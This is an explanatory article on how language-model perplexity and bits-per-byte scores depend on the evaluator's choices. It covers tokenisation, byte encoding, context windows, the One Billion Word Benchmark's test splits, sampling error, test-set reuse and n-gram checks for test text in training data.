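Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's caution that Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Converting both curves to bits per byte would put them in the same units, but the text would still differ. Researchers can test open-weight models on the same text because anyone can download and run them. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines how quickly such models gain abilities at a given perplexity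 and reports similar trends with code, web text and mixed training data.

### One text, many tokenisations

Bits per byte fixes the denominator, but evaluators can still calculate the total number of bits in different ways. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, use the string "cab" as an example. If the vocabulary contains a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, a model can produce the string as cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b. The tokeniser always chooses the same tokenisation, and the usual score counts only that one.

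The model's full probability for a text is the sum of its probabilities for every possible tokenisation. Computing this sum is called marginalising. Suppose a model gives the default tokenisation of "cab" a probability of 0.0100 and the other three a combined probability of 0.0005. The usual score, which counts only the default tokenisation, is 6.64 bits, while the full probability of 0.0105 gives 6.57 bits. The sum is never smaller than any of its terms, so the usual score can overstate the number of bits but never understate it.

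Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue that the sum over all tokenisations better reflects what the model can do, because the usual score also penalises it for the tokeniser's choices. The number of tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they estimated the sum from 128 tokenisations of each document. In their sampling methods, a separate program proposes tokenisations, and they divide the model's probability for each one by the chance that the program would propose it, so that the tokenisations proposed most often don't dominate the estimate.

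Their models were trained on news. On English news from the test set, the best estimate in their main comparison lowered perplexity per word from 22.62 to 22.56. On abstracts of scientific papers, which were much less like the training data, perplexity fell from 179.20 to 175.87, or 1.9%. On German web pages it fell by 0.9%.

The estimates can also be badly wrong. Simple random sampling raised the perplexity on the German web pages from 194.02 to 206.89. The true value can't be above 194.02, so the samples must have left out tokenisations that carried much of the probability. Cao and Rimell found that models copied a repeated word well only if its tokens were the same as before, which is one reason to choose samples carefully. On the English news test, the average loss on repeated words was 4.19 at their first appearance, 2.59 when they returned with the same tokens and 16.69 when they returned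 with different ones.

Chirkova and colleagues developed a sampling method that works with any tokeniser and applied it to GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. The table gives some of their results in bits per character.

| Model and text | Default tokenisation | Estimated sum | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.30% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.108 | 1.103 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.961 | 1.930 | 1.56% |
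| GPT-2, speech transcripts | 1.023 | 1.003 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, speech transcripts | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.243 | 1.227 | 1.31% |

These percentages are on a different scale from Cao and Rimell's. A 1.9% drop from a perplexity of 179 saves only 0.36% of the bits, well within the range in this table. The largest savings are on text with long, complex words or text unlike the training data.

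The correction matters most when it affects two models differently. On the speech transcripts, it reduces BLOOM's lead over GPT-2 from 0.121 to 0.103 bits per character. Even this comparison is slightly uncertain, because with samples of 800 tokens each, the two models may not have been scored on exactly the same text.

Vieira and colleagues correct the same problem in the opposite way. They assign zero probability to every tokenisation that the tokeniser would never produce, and divide the freed probability among the permitted ones. In their exact version, each string's code length falls by −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the probability that the model generates a string in a permitted tokenisation. Their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B fall by 1.4 bits per string, which implies that Z is about 0.38. On WikiText this is a small reduction, from 248.2 to 246.8 bits. A version that needs less computation,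 which removes forbidden tokens one step at a time, lowers the figure to 245.8 bits.

A team could use either correction or neither, but should treat every model the same way. In the invented comparison, model A's lead of about 3% in bits per byte is larger than any of these measured corrections, but a correction could reverse a lead of 0.5%.

### Which word pays for the space

Most English tokenisers attach a space to the front of a word, which makes the probabilities of individual words misleading. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) gives the example of " matron", which GPT-2 splits into " mat" and "ron". Because the probability of " mat" includes all the cases in which the word continues, multiplying the token probabilities can never make "matron" more likely than "mat", even after "I was a", where "matron" fits better.

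Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, give a correction that Oh and Schuler also found:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(new word next, after this word) / P(new word next, before this word)

Suppose the model gives " mat" a probability of 0.01, then a probability of 0.05 that the word ends there, and gives " in" a probability of 0.02 as the next token. Suppose also that a space is certain before "mat" and after "in". Without the correction, "mat" contributes 6.6 bits and "in" contributes 5.6. With it, "mat" contributes 11.0 bits and "in" contributes 1.3. The total remains 12.3 bits, but the correction moves 4.3 bits from "in" to "mat".

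Over a whole text, these transfers cancel except at the edges, so perplexity and bits per byte hardly change. But the correction matters when a researcher compares a fragment model's word probabilities with those that Google released for the One Billion Word baselines. It is necessary for GPT models, Pythia and Mistral, but not for models whose tokenisers mark the ends of words. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two linguistic studies with the correction, the measurements changed by statistically significant amounts but the conclusions stayed the same.

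### Bytes favour some scripts

UTF-8 uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two to four for a character in most other scripts. *Between words and characters* (2021) therefore describes bytes as another predefined tokenisation that affects languages differently. In *A Bit of a Problem*, Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) compared translations of the same content and found that Burmese takes 5.10 times as many bytes as English, and Georgian 4.34 times.

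A larger byte count lowers bits per byte, which makes the score look better. Suppose a model encodes a 1,250-byte English passage in 1,000 bits, or 0.80 bits per byte. The Burmese translation would take about 6,375 bytes. If the model used 2,000 bits for it, twice as many for the same content, the score would be 0.31 bits per byte.

Much of the extra length is easy to predict. When Arnett and colleagues compressed their texts with gzip, one language went from taking 4.0 times as many bytes as English to about 1.7 times as many. To compare a model's performance in two languages, evaluators could instead compare the total bits for translations of the same passage.

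The bias does not change the ranking of two models on the same Burmese text, because both totals are divided by the same number. It does affect an average over several languages, because languages with longer encodings get more weight for the same content. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) similarly warns that its two-megabyte samples contain different amounts of text in different languages, and describes its measurements as most reliable within one language.

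The byte counts also have to use the same encoding. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proposes using UTF-16 for some text to reduce the disparities between scripts. UTF-16 uses two bytes for each ordinary English letter, so dividing by the UTF-16 length would halve model A's score from 0.837 to about 0.42 bits per byte, even though its predictions would be the same.

### Context length and overlapping windows

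A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so evaluators have to divide longer texts into segments. The first tokens of each segment have little context before them. Gao and colleagues plotted loss against position for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found that later tokens were easier to predict.

The evaluation on The Pile split each document into non-overlapping segments and scored every token once. Segments were up to 1,024 tokens long for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3, the maximum for each model. Part of GPT-3's lead therefore comes from starting without earlier context half as often in long documents.

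Overlapping windows reduce this penalty. The evaluator moves the window forward by less than its full length and scores only the new tokens, using the earlier ones in the window as context. The next table shows the effect on a 4,096-token document, assuming an average loss of 3.0 nats on tokens with fewer than 512 tokens before them in the window and 2.5 nats on the rest.

| Windows | Runs of the model | Average loss in nats | Token perplexity |
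|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens, no overlap | 4 | 2.75 | 15.6 |
| 2,048 tokens, no overlap | 2 | 2.63 | 13.8 |
| 1,024 tokens, half overlapping | 7 | 2.56 | 13.0 |

Every row uses the same model and text. The losses are invented, but the example shows that a team could report a 17% lower perplexity just by overlapping its windows, which requires more computation.

Huang and colleagues used sliding windows and limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context. They reasoned that the questions in their other tests were short, so a long window would improve a model's compression without helping it answer those questions. An evaluator testing how well models use long documents could reasonably give each model its full window.

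The same token limit covers different amounts of text for models with different tokenisers. With the tokenisers in the invented comparison, 1,900 tokens would cover about 8,200 bytes for model A but only 6,650 for model B. Setting the limit in bytes would remove this difference.

### Where documents begin and end

Evaluators also choose whether to score documents separately or join them into one long sequence. Gao and colleagues describe joining as common practice but scored documents separately, as did Magnusson and colleagues. In a joined sequence, one document can give the model clues about the language or style of the next, even if they are on different subjects.

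This choice matters most for short documents. A Wikipedia article in The Pile averages about 270 tokens at GPT-2's average token length, so nearly all its text is close to the beginning. A book averages about 137,000 tokens, so its opening hardly affects the score. The documents in the One Billion Word Benchmark are single sentences in random order, so joining them would supply context from unrelated news stories.

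Some evaluators skip the first token because nothing comes before it. Suppose the first token of a 270-token article has a loss of 10 nats and the others average 3.0. The perplexity is 20.6 with the first token included and 20.1 without it.

A separator between documents, or a marker at the end of each one, is another token for the model to predict. This adds bits to the total loss but no bytes to the original text, so evaluators have to agree whether to include it.

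Results for GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank suggest how much these settings can matter together. Radford and colleagues' 762-million-parameter model had a perplexity of about 40 per word. Vieira and colleagues tested GPT-2 large, which is the same size, on the 3,761 lines of the test set. They scored each line separately, including the prediction that it ends, and the average was 189.4 bits per line. At about 22 words per line, that is 8.7 bits per word, or a perplexity of over 400.

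Radford and colleagues also restored natural spacing, so context and end markers can't fully explain the tenfold difference. But the end markers alone could raise the perplexity substantially, because GPT-2 was trained on whole web pages, which rarely stop after one sentence. If each marker took 10 bits to encode, the markers would add 0.46 bits per word and raise the perplexity by 37%.

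## Drawing the held-out and test sets

Two evaluators who use the same cleaning, units and context windows can still report different scores if they test on different sentences. A benchmark's builders choose the test sentences when they divide the corpus into training, validation and test sets. That choice also determines how closely the test text resembles the training text and how much context a model can use.

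### The One Billion Word split

Chelba and colleagues shuffled all their sentences and split them into 100 partitions, keeping 99 for training and holding out one. They then shuffled the held-out sentences again and split them into 50 smaller partitions. They used one as the test set and reserved the other 49 for future experiments.

| Portion | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 99 partitions | 30,301,028 | 798,947,561 |
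| Test, 1 small partition | 6,075 | 159,658 |
| Reserved, 49 small partitions | 300,613 | about 7.9 million |

The sentence counts come from *BlackOut* (2015), a paper on training networks with very large vocabularies. The training word count comes from *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019). The word counts include end-of-sentence markers but not start markers.

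Google's team probably built the vocabulary from the training text alone, without the test words, despite the order of steps in its paper. Adding one start marker per sentence to the training words counted above gives 829,248,589, which is within 2,400 of the total Chelba and colleagues report for the deduplicated text. The held-out sentences would add more than 8 million, so the published total seems to cover only the training set. In *Connecting and Comparing Language Model Interpolation Techniques*, Pusateri, Van Gysel and colleagues (2019) kept every word that occurred at least three times in the training data and got 793,000 words, which matches the official list.

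### What happened to the other 49 partitions

Researchers have used the reserved partitions without an agreed plan. Choe and colleagues found no standard validation set, so they used the second small partition, which has 165,560 words. Pusateri and colleagues assigned the first ten partitions to testing and the other 40 to validation, then drew samples from each group. The word probabilities that Google released for its n-gram models cover ten held-out sets.

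Some popular software also counts the reserved sentences as test data. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for One Billion Word Language Model Benchmark* lists a training set and a "test" set of 306,688 sentences, the sum of the 6,075 test sentences and the 300,613 reserved ones. Hugging Face's loading program reads every small held-out file and labels them all "test". TensorFlow gives the same count, whereas the loader in GluonNLP reads only the first file. A score reported on "the test set" could therefore be based on either 6,075 sentences or about 50 times as many.

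This hardly changes the score of a finished model, because both sets are random samples of the same news text, but it leaves users of the larger set without separate validation data. If a team tunes its model on some of the held-out files and then reports a score on all of them, it has tuned on part of its test set.

Recent papers also differ in what they call the held-out text. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) introduced MDLM, a model that fills in masked words, and reports a perplexity of at most 27.04 on the test split. *Partition Generative Modeling* (2025) retrained MDLM, reported a validation perplexity of 27.67, and compared it directly with the 27.04. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* lists MDLM at 31.78 under test perplexities, while Zalouk, Counathe and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out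 Transformers*, list it at 31.80 under validation perplexities.

The gap between 27.04 and 31.78 is 0.23 bits per token, far too large to come from a different random sample of sentences. A likelier cause is packing, or joining sentences to fill each 128-token sequence. *Partition Generative Modeling* pads each short sentence with blanks instead. Zalouk and colleagues mark one result in their table as unpacked, which implies that they packed the sentences for MDLM. *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) treats the packed and unpacked versions as separate experiments. A reader who saw only "MDLM on LM1B" could easily mistake this difference in data preparation for a difference in model quality.

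### What shuffled sentences measure

Chelba and colleagues could not have kept articles whole, because the news files they downloaded already had their sentences in random order. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) quotes the sentence "Well, Dexter caught up with me" from the corpus. An earlier sentence in the article may have introduced Dexter, but a model tested on the benchmark has to predict his name from only "Well" and a comma.

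Chelba and colleagues warn that the corpus is therefore not useful for testing models that carry context from one sentence to the next. Choe and colleagues' results show that such context helps little. Their network reads up to 512 bytes, across sentence boundaries, and scored 0.874055 bits per byte with the full context for every prediction. When they saved computation by letting the context fall as low as 256 bytes, the score worsened only to 0.87413. About 95% of the training sentences are shorter than 256 bytes, so nearly all the text they dropped belonged to unrelated sentences.

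*Transformer-XL* (2019) cites a finding that an older type of recurrent network uses about 200 words of context on average. A One Billion Word test sentence averages 26 words, including its end marker, so an improvement in how a model uses the other 174 words would not show up in the score.

Choosing test sentences at random also makes them unusually similar to the training text. Choe and colleagues counted an average of 5.175 bytes per word in both the test partition and their validation partition, and 5.173 in the training set. The test and training sets also share subject matter. If the corpus contains all 20 sentences of a news report and one falls in the test set, nearly all the other 19 will be in the training set. A model can learn the names of the people involved from those sentences, even if none is a near-duplicate of the test sentence.

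The benchmark thus measures how well a model learns the wording of 2007–2011 news from a very large sample of separate sentences. This is a reasonable test for a phone keyboard or a dictation system, where messages are short and the developer has plenty of similar text. Merity and colleagues consider random sentence order unrealistic for most other uses of language, and partly for that reason they built WikiText from whole articles.

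### GPT-2's weak result

GPT-2 beat the best published result on seven of the eight benchmarks that Radford and colleagues tried, without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity of 42.16 was nearly twice Transformer-XL's 21.8 from a month earlier, a difference of 0.95 bits per word. OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on one billion word* lists five networks from 2016 and 2017 that also did better than GPT-2, with perplexities between 30.0 and 36.0.

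Radford and colleagues suggest that the shuffled sentences and the large training set caused the gap. Shuffling can't explain it alone, since Transformer-XL had to predict the same isolated sentences. But shuffling took away an advantage GPT-2 had on benchmarks with longer passages, where it could use up to 1,024 tokens to work out the subject and style. The training set probably accounts for more of the gap. Transformer-XL had learned from about 800 million words of the same news sources, including many sentences from the same articles, while GPT-2's competitors on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 had only one or two million words to learn from. The score of 42.16 is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 was a worse general predictor of English than the networks of 2016.

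### Sections, articles, books and web pages

Other benchmarks hold out larger pieces of text. The table compares their designs.

| Benchmark | What the builders held out | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Consecutive newspaper sections | 929,590 words | 73,761 words | 82,431 words |
| enwik8 | The end of the file | 90 million bytes | 5 million bytes | 5 million bytes |
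| WikiText-2 | Whole articles | 600 articles | 60 articles | 60 articles |
| WikiText-103 | Whole articles | 28,475 articles | 60 articles | 60 articles |
| PG-19 | Whole books | 28,602 books | 50 books | 100 books |
| C4 | Random web pages | about 365 million pages | about 365,000 pages | none |
| The Pile | Random documents | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The Penn Treebank has 25 numbered sections of the *Wall Street Journal*. Language modellers train on sections 0 to 20, validate on 21 and 22, and test on 23 and 24. Consecutive sections keep the sentences in order, so a name in one sentence can help a model predict the next one. But the test set then depends on what the newspaper covered in those sections. The enwik8 test set likewise consists of whichever Wikipedia articles come last in the file.

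Builders can avoid that dependence by choosing whole documents from across the collection. WikiText's test articles average about 4,100 tokens, which is long enough to test whether a model can use a name from several paragraphs earlier. The test books in PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919, average about 70,000 words of continuous text.

Builders of web-page datasets have so many documents that they can hold out just a tiny fraction. The 0.1% held out from the Pile is still more than a gigabyte. C4 has no test set, so researchers usually report scores on its validation set, which they may also have used for tuning.

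Evaluators sometimes use only part of the test set. Gao and colleagues compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a tenth of The Pile's test data because OpenAI charged for access to GPT-3. That sample, a tenth of a gigabyte, is ample for an overall average but too small for some components. For example, a 0.1% test split of PG-19, one of The Pile's 22 sources, would contain about 29 books, and a tenth of that would be about three.

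Some corpora come without a split, so each team must make its own. For OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training set, *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* reserves the last 100,000 documents for validation.

When a team makes its own splits and trains on more than one amount of text, one training set can overlap with another's validation set. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) compares small models trained on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with others trained on a standard collection called BabyLM. For each corpus, it shuffles whole documents and makes training sets of 10 million and 37 million words, each with its own validation set. The larger training set contains all of the smaller one and may contain documents from the smaller one's validation set. Comparing models trained on the two sets using that validation set would then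 favour the model with more training data. The study avoids this by using the validation sets only to monitor training and taking its final scores from outside benchmarks.

### Compression contests need no split

The Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing Wikipedia text, has no held-out data at all. It began in 2006 with enwik8 and moved in 2020 to the first billion bytes of the same file. The score is

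total size = size of the compressed text + size of the program that restores it

A program that predicts text well can compress it well, for the reasons given in the section on cross-entropy. The program may learn from the text as it goes, because it must predict each byte before learning from it. It gains nothing by storing passages in advance, since every stored byte counts towards the total. A program that contained the whole text would need no compressed file, but would itself be larger than a billion bytes.

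This rule penalises large models heavily. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters would take up 3 billion bytes at two bytes each, three times the size of the text, so no improvement in its predictions could make it competitive. The contest measures how briefly a program and its output can describe one particular text. A held-out test instead uses perplexity to measure how well a trained model predicts new text, and adds no penalty for the model's size.

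### Splits by date

A random split mixes old and new text in both the training and test sets, but people use most language models on text written after the training data. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou and colleagues argue that text is a time series, and that researchers should train on the earlier part and test on the text that follows.

"Mind the Gap" (Lazaridou et al., 2021) compared pairs of models trained on equal amounts of text and tested on text from 2018 and 2019. One model's training data ended before the test period, while the other's included some text from that period. The first model's perplexity was about 6% higher on WMT news, 8% higher on abstracts of scientific papers and 16% higher on another news collection. The disadvantage grew as the test text became more recent, and making the model larger did not remove it. A team that relied on a random split would have missed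 this problem and might have concluded that it only needed a larger model.

According to Google, Chelba and colleagues' source consisted of five files, one for each year from 2007 to 2011, so they could have split the data by date and held out 2011. The scripts merged the files instead, and the finished corpus does not record the year of any sentence.

The age of the benchmark's news doesn't matter much when a model trains on the benchmark's own training set, because the training and test sentences come from the same years, but it does matter for models trained on other text. Ngo and colleagues trained models with 128 million parameters on 10 gigabytes of web text from 2013, 2016 or 2020 and tested them on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Models trained on later text had higher perplexity. The web archive may also have changed in ways unrelated to the news, so the age of the text may not explain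 the whole trend.

A model with more current knowledge can therefore get a worse score. Ngo and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the benchmark only to test how well a model learns a fixed body of text, not to measure general language ability.

### Standard splits and random splits

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, tested whether conclusions depend on using one customary division of the data. They re-ran nine part-of-speech taggers (programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on) whose developers had each claimed the best result to date on the standard split of the *Wall Street Journal* text. They reproduced those results, but some of the rankings did not hold up reliably when they divided the same text at random. They recommended using random splits.

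Søgaard and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2021) that random splits are also too optimistic, because the training and test text still come from the same collection. They tried harder splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even on the most difficult splits, models often made fewer errors than on newly collected text of the same kind. They prefer using several independent test sets, with several deliberately biased splits as a fallback.

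Neither paper measured perplexity, but both arguments apply to it. Repeated random splits can show whether one model's lead over another depends on a particular set of sentences, but not whether the lead would hold for a different newspaper or year. With the One Billion Word Benchmark, a team can run a version of the first check without retraining by scoring both models on each of its 50 small partitions and counting how often the ranking changes.

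### How precise is a perplexity?

A test set is a sample, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. The typical size of this difference is the standard error. If the model's losses on individual words have a standard deviation of s bits, and the n words are independent, then

standard error = s / √n

Common words may take 1 bit each and unusual names 20, so a standard deviation of s = 4 bits per word is plausible. For the One Billion Word test set, the standard error is then 4 / √159,658, or 0.010 bits per word. This is about 0.7% of the perplexity, since 2^0.010 is about 1.007. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors, so a different sample of sentences from the same source could easily have given the Kneser-Ney model a perplexity anywhere from 66.7 to 68.5 instead of 67.6.

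The ranges in published tables often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test sentences. Zalouk and colleagues report a perplexity of 31.02 ± 0.04 for their model and 31.04 ± 0.09 for a rival. They calculated these ranges from five evaluations with different random seeds, so the ranges measure only the randomness in estimating this type of model's perplexity. The choice of sentences would add an uncertainty of about 0.2 if they tested on the single partition of 6,075 sentences, or about 0.03 if they tested on all 306,688.

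### Words from the same document

Words in one document are not independent. An article about chemistry may be difficult throughout, while a sports report may be easy throughout, so each further word from the same article provides less new information than a word from a different one. If every document has m words, and r is the correlation between the losses on two words from the same document, then

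standard error = s × √((1 + (m − 1) × r) / n)

The next table uses s = 4 and r = 0.01. Even a correlation this small means that the average loss varies by about 0.4 bits per word from one document to another.

| Test set | Words | Separate pieces | Error with independent words | Error with r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word, 1 small partition | 159,658 | 6,075 sentences | 0.7% | 0.8% |
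| One Billion Word, all 50 | about 8.1 million | 306,688 sentences | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| WikiText | 245,569 | 60 articles | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| PG-19 | about 7 million | 100 books | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The correlation is invented, and the true value would differ between benchmarks. But with any similar value, the number of documents affects the precision of a score far more than the number of words. PG-19 has 28 times as many test words as WikiText, yet its score is only slightly more precise because the words come from 100 books. The One Billion Word Benchmark gains precision from its shuffled sentences, which come from thousands of different articles.

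Pusateri and colleagues encountered this effect when they made their own validation and test sets from WikiText. They drew random lines until each set had about 90,000 words, but a line in WikiText is often a whole paragraph. Their best model had a perplexity of 219.3 on the validation set and 229.5 on the test set, a difference of 4.7%. If words were independent and s were 4, a typical difference would be 1.3%. They attribute the mismatch to the long lines.

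Builders can take a short passage from each of many documents to reduce the error without scoring more text. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) takes one 1,025-byte passage from each of about 4,100 web pages on 3,700 different sites. The model reads the first 256 bytes as context and predicts the next 768, which gives 3.15 million scored bytes. Fewer than ten books would supply the same amount of text. Such a test, however, can't measure how well a model uses long documents.

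### Comparing models on the same text

The error is much smaller when comparing two models on the same words, because a hard sentence usually raises both losses. The error then depends on the spread of the difference between the two losses on each word. If that spread is 1 bit instead of 4, the standard error on the One Billion Word test set is 0.0025 bits, or less than 0.2% of perplexity. This calculation is possible for Google's n-gram models because Google released their word probabilities, as *1-billion-word-language-modeling-benchmark* describes.

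Pusateri and colleagues' WikiText results illustrate the advantage. They compared a simple average of several n-gram models with a method that adjusts the models' weights to the preceding words. The simple average scored 226.1 on the validation set and 235.6 on the test set (lower is better). Both methods did over 4% worse on the test set, but the adaptive method's lead fell only from 3.0% to 2.6%.

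A comparison with a rival's score copied from an earlier publication can't use this pairing. If the two teams tested on different samples, the comparison is subject to the full sampling error of both scores and to any difference in preparation.

### Reusing one test set

Researchers have tested models on the same 6,075 sentences since 2013, so the bias from picking whichever of many variants scores best on the test set has had years to build up. The size of that bias depends on the sampling error.

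Suppose a team tries 50 equally good variants of a model, and chance moves each variant's score by about 0.0025 bits (one standard error) relative to the others. The best of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors better than the true value. The team would therefore report an improvement of 0.0056 bits, or 0.4% of perplexity, that would disappear on new text. With 1,000 variants, this false improvement would grow only to about 0.6%.

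The false gain is larger on a test set with few documents. With the same correlation of 0.01, the standard error of a paired comparison on WikiText is 0.013 bits, so the best of 50 equally good variants would appear about 2% better.

False gains can also accumulate across papers. If ten teams in turn each try 50 changes to the previous winner and keep the best, the One Billion Word score could improve by 0.056 bits per word, or about 4% in perplexity, without any real progress. This is close to a worst case, because most small changes alter a model's predictions by less than 1 bit per word and some are real improvements. Reusing the test set can't by itself explain a fall in perplexity as large as the one from 67.6 in 2013 to 21.8 in 2019, but it could explain a 1% lead over a model that a different team trained and tuned.

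To check whether selection inflated published scores, a team can take published models tuned against the first partition and score them on one of the reserved partitions. If the newer models lose part of their lead over the older ones, selection contributed to the original scores. This only works for models whose developers never used the reserved partitions, and anyone who loaded the benchmark through Hugging Face or TensorFlow received all 50 partitions as the test set.

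## Checking outside training data for test text

Tuning many models on one test set can distort scores even if no test sentence enters the training data. Models trained on web pages have a more direct problem, because their training data may include the test set. The One Billion Word models of 2013 to 2019 mostly learned from the benchmark's own training set, so Chelba and colleagues could limit the overlap by removing duplicate sentences before the split. They can't control what is in a web crawl, which may include the news article that a test sentence came from, a page that quotes it, or an uploaded copy of the whole benchmark.

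The developers who choose the training data have to check it for test text. They usually look for shared n-grams. MinHash compares whole documents, so it would usually miss a test sentence inside a long web page.

### How an n-gram check works

An n-gram check has four steps:

1. Normalise both texts, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. GPT-2's developers put everything in lower case and kept only letters, digits and single spaces.
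2. Store the n-grams of the training text. For GPT-2, this was a Bloom filter of 8-grams, large enough that at most one lookup in 100 million would report a false match.
3. Look up every n-gram of the test text.
4. Apply a threshold. Some developers flag a passage after a single match, while others require most of it to match.

The choice of n, the number of consecutive words that must match, can decide the result. Suppose a test sentence reads "The council voted on Monday to close the old bridge for repairs until the end of March", and a web page in the training data has the same sentence with "Tuesday" instead of "Monday". The longest run of words the two sentences share is the 12 words after the day, so a check with n = 8 flags the test sentence but a check with n = 13 does not.

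| | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams in the test sentence | 10 | 5 |
| N-grams also on the web page | 5 | 0 |
| Verdict if one match is enough | overlap | clean |

The last 12 words are identical, so five 8-grams match. No 13-gram matches, because every 13-gram in the test sentence includes "Monday".

A small n causes the opposite error. The phrase "the United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit" contains three 8-grams, so an 8-gram check would flag any two articles that use it, while a 13-gram check would not.

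A benchmark's formatting can also hide matches. The One Billion Word Benchmark has "didn 't" where a web page has "didn't". If the program deletes apostrophes, these become "didn t" and "didnt", and the n-grams that include them no longer match. In the Penn Treebank, UNK replaces 4.8% of the words. If these were scattered at random, about 53% of the 13-grams would be free of UNK. The check would miss the rest even if the original newspaper articles were all in the training data.

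### GPT-2's overlap with the benchmarks

Radford and colleagues measured what share of each test set's 8-grams also occurred in GPT-2's web text, and what share occurred in the benchmark's own training set.

| Test set | Overlap with its own training set | Overlap with GPT-2's web text |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |
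| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 13.19% | 3.75% |

The One Billion Word test set overlapped 3.5 times as much with its own training set as with GPT-2's. Across the six benchmarks, test sets overlapped by an average of 5.9% with their own training sets and 3.2% with GPT-2's. On most of them, GPT-2 could therefore copy less of the test text from its training data than competing models, which had trained on the benchmarks' own training sets.

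Common phrases account for only some of the overlap. One of WikiText-103's 60 test articles is also in its training set, and Wikipedia's editors reused paragraphs across related articles, such as those on battles of the Korean War.

The overlap with web text had little effect on GPT-2's score on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage. When Radford and colleagues excluded every example with any overlap, perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.7, probably because just one example in 200 overlapped substantially. LAMBADA was the only word-prediction test for which they recalculated the score.

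### GPT-3's filter and its bug

GPT-3's developers tried to remove the overlap before training, a step known as decontamination. They searched for 13-grams that occurred in both the training data and any of their test sets, and deleted each match along with a 200-character window around it, which split the document into pieces. They dropped pieces shorter than 200 characters and discarded any document that broke into more than 10 pieces. An earlier version of the filter had deleted the whole document after one match, which could remove an entire book because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line of it.

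The filter ignored 13-grams that matched more than 10 training documents, since most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. But the filter would also miss a test sentence from a news agency report that 11 newspapers had printed, unless deduplication had already removed the extra copies.

A bug made the filter for removing test text from GPT-3's training data fail on long documents such as books. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, retraining the model would have cost too much. The team left out the four Wikipedia-based benchmarks because the training data contained all of their text, and the One Billion Word Benchmark because it contained a large part of it. The only traditional perplexity benchmark the paper reports is the Penn Treebank, which predates the modern internet. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.50 on it, compared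 with 35.8 for GPT-2. In the benchmark's text, placeholders replace numbers and rare words.

For the other tests, the developers compared the score on all examples with the score on those that shared no n-gram with the training data. The check flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension tests. In every match the developers inspected, however, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. Such overlap matters much more for perplexity, because the model has to predict the passage itself.

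*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's Gopher model, points out that GPT-3's developers still reported results for question answering, translation and arithmetic. Memorization could raise those scores in ways an n-gram filter may not detect. The paper suggests that overlap may simply be easier to measure in language modelling.

### Three ways to deal with overlap

Developers can remove matching text from the training data, remove it from the test set, or test on text written after training ended.

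| Response | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove matches from the training data | Searching the whole corpus before training | Misses reworded text and benchmarks published later |
| Remove matches from the test set | Searching the corpus and scoring the model again | The remaining text may be easier or harder |
| Test on newer text | Collecting new text and testing every model on it | New pages may copy old ones, and new topics may be harder to predict |

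Removing matches from the training data usually discards little text. *FLUX* describes a check against nine question-answering benchmarks that flagged only 243 of about 62 million documents. But a small number of documents can affect many test questions. The 117 that matched MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, overlapped with 322 of its questions. New benchmarks also keep appearing after training, and removing their matches is harder because the model would have to be trained again.

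Removing matches from the test set works for a finished model, provided someone can search its training data. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) presents a graded version of this method. It divides the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and finds the 10 most similar passages in the training data for each chunk. The longest run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of these passages, divided by the chunk's length, gives an overlap r between 0 and 1. The score for a chosen limit α is

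bits per byte(α) = total bits for chunks with r ≤ α / total bytes in those chunks

With α = 1, this is the ordinary score, and with a low α it covers only text that is mostly new. A large difference between the two scores suggests that the model benefits from overlap.

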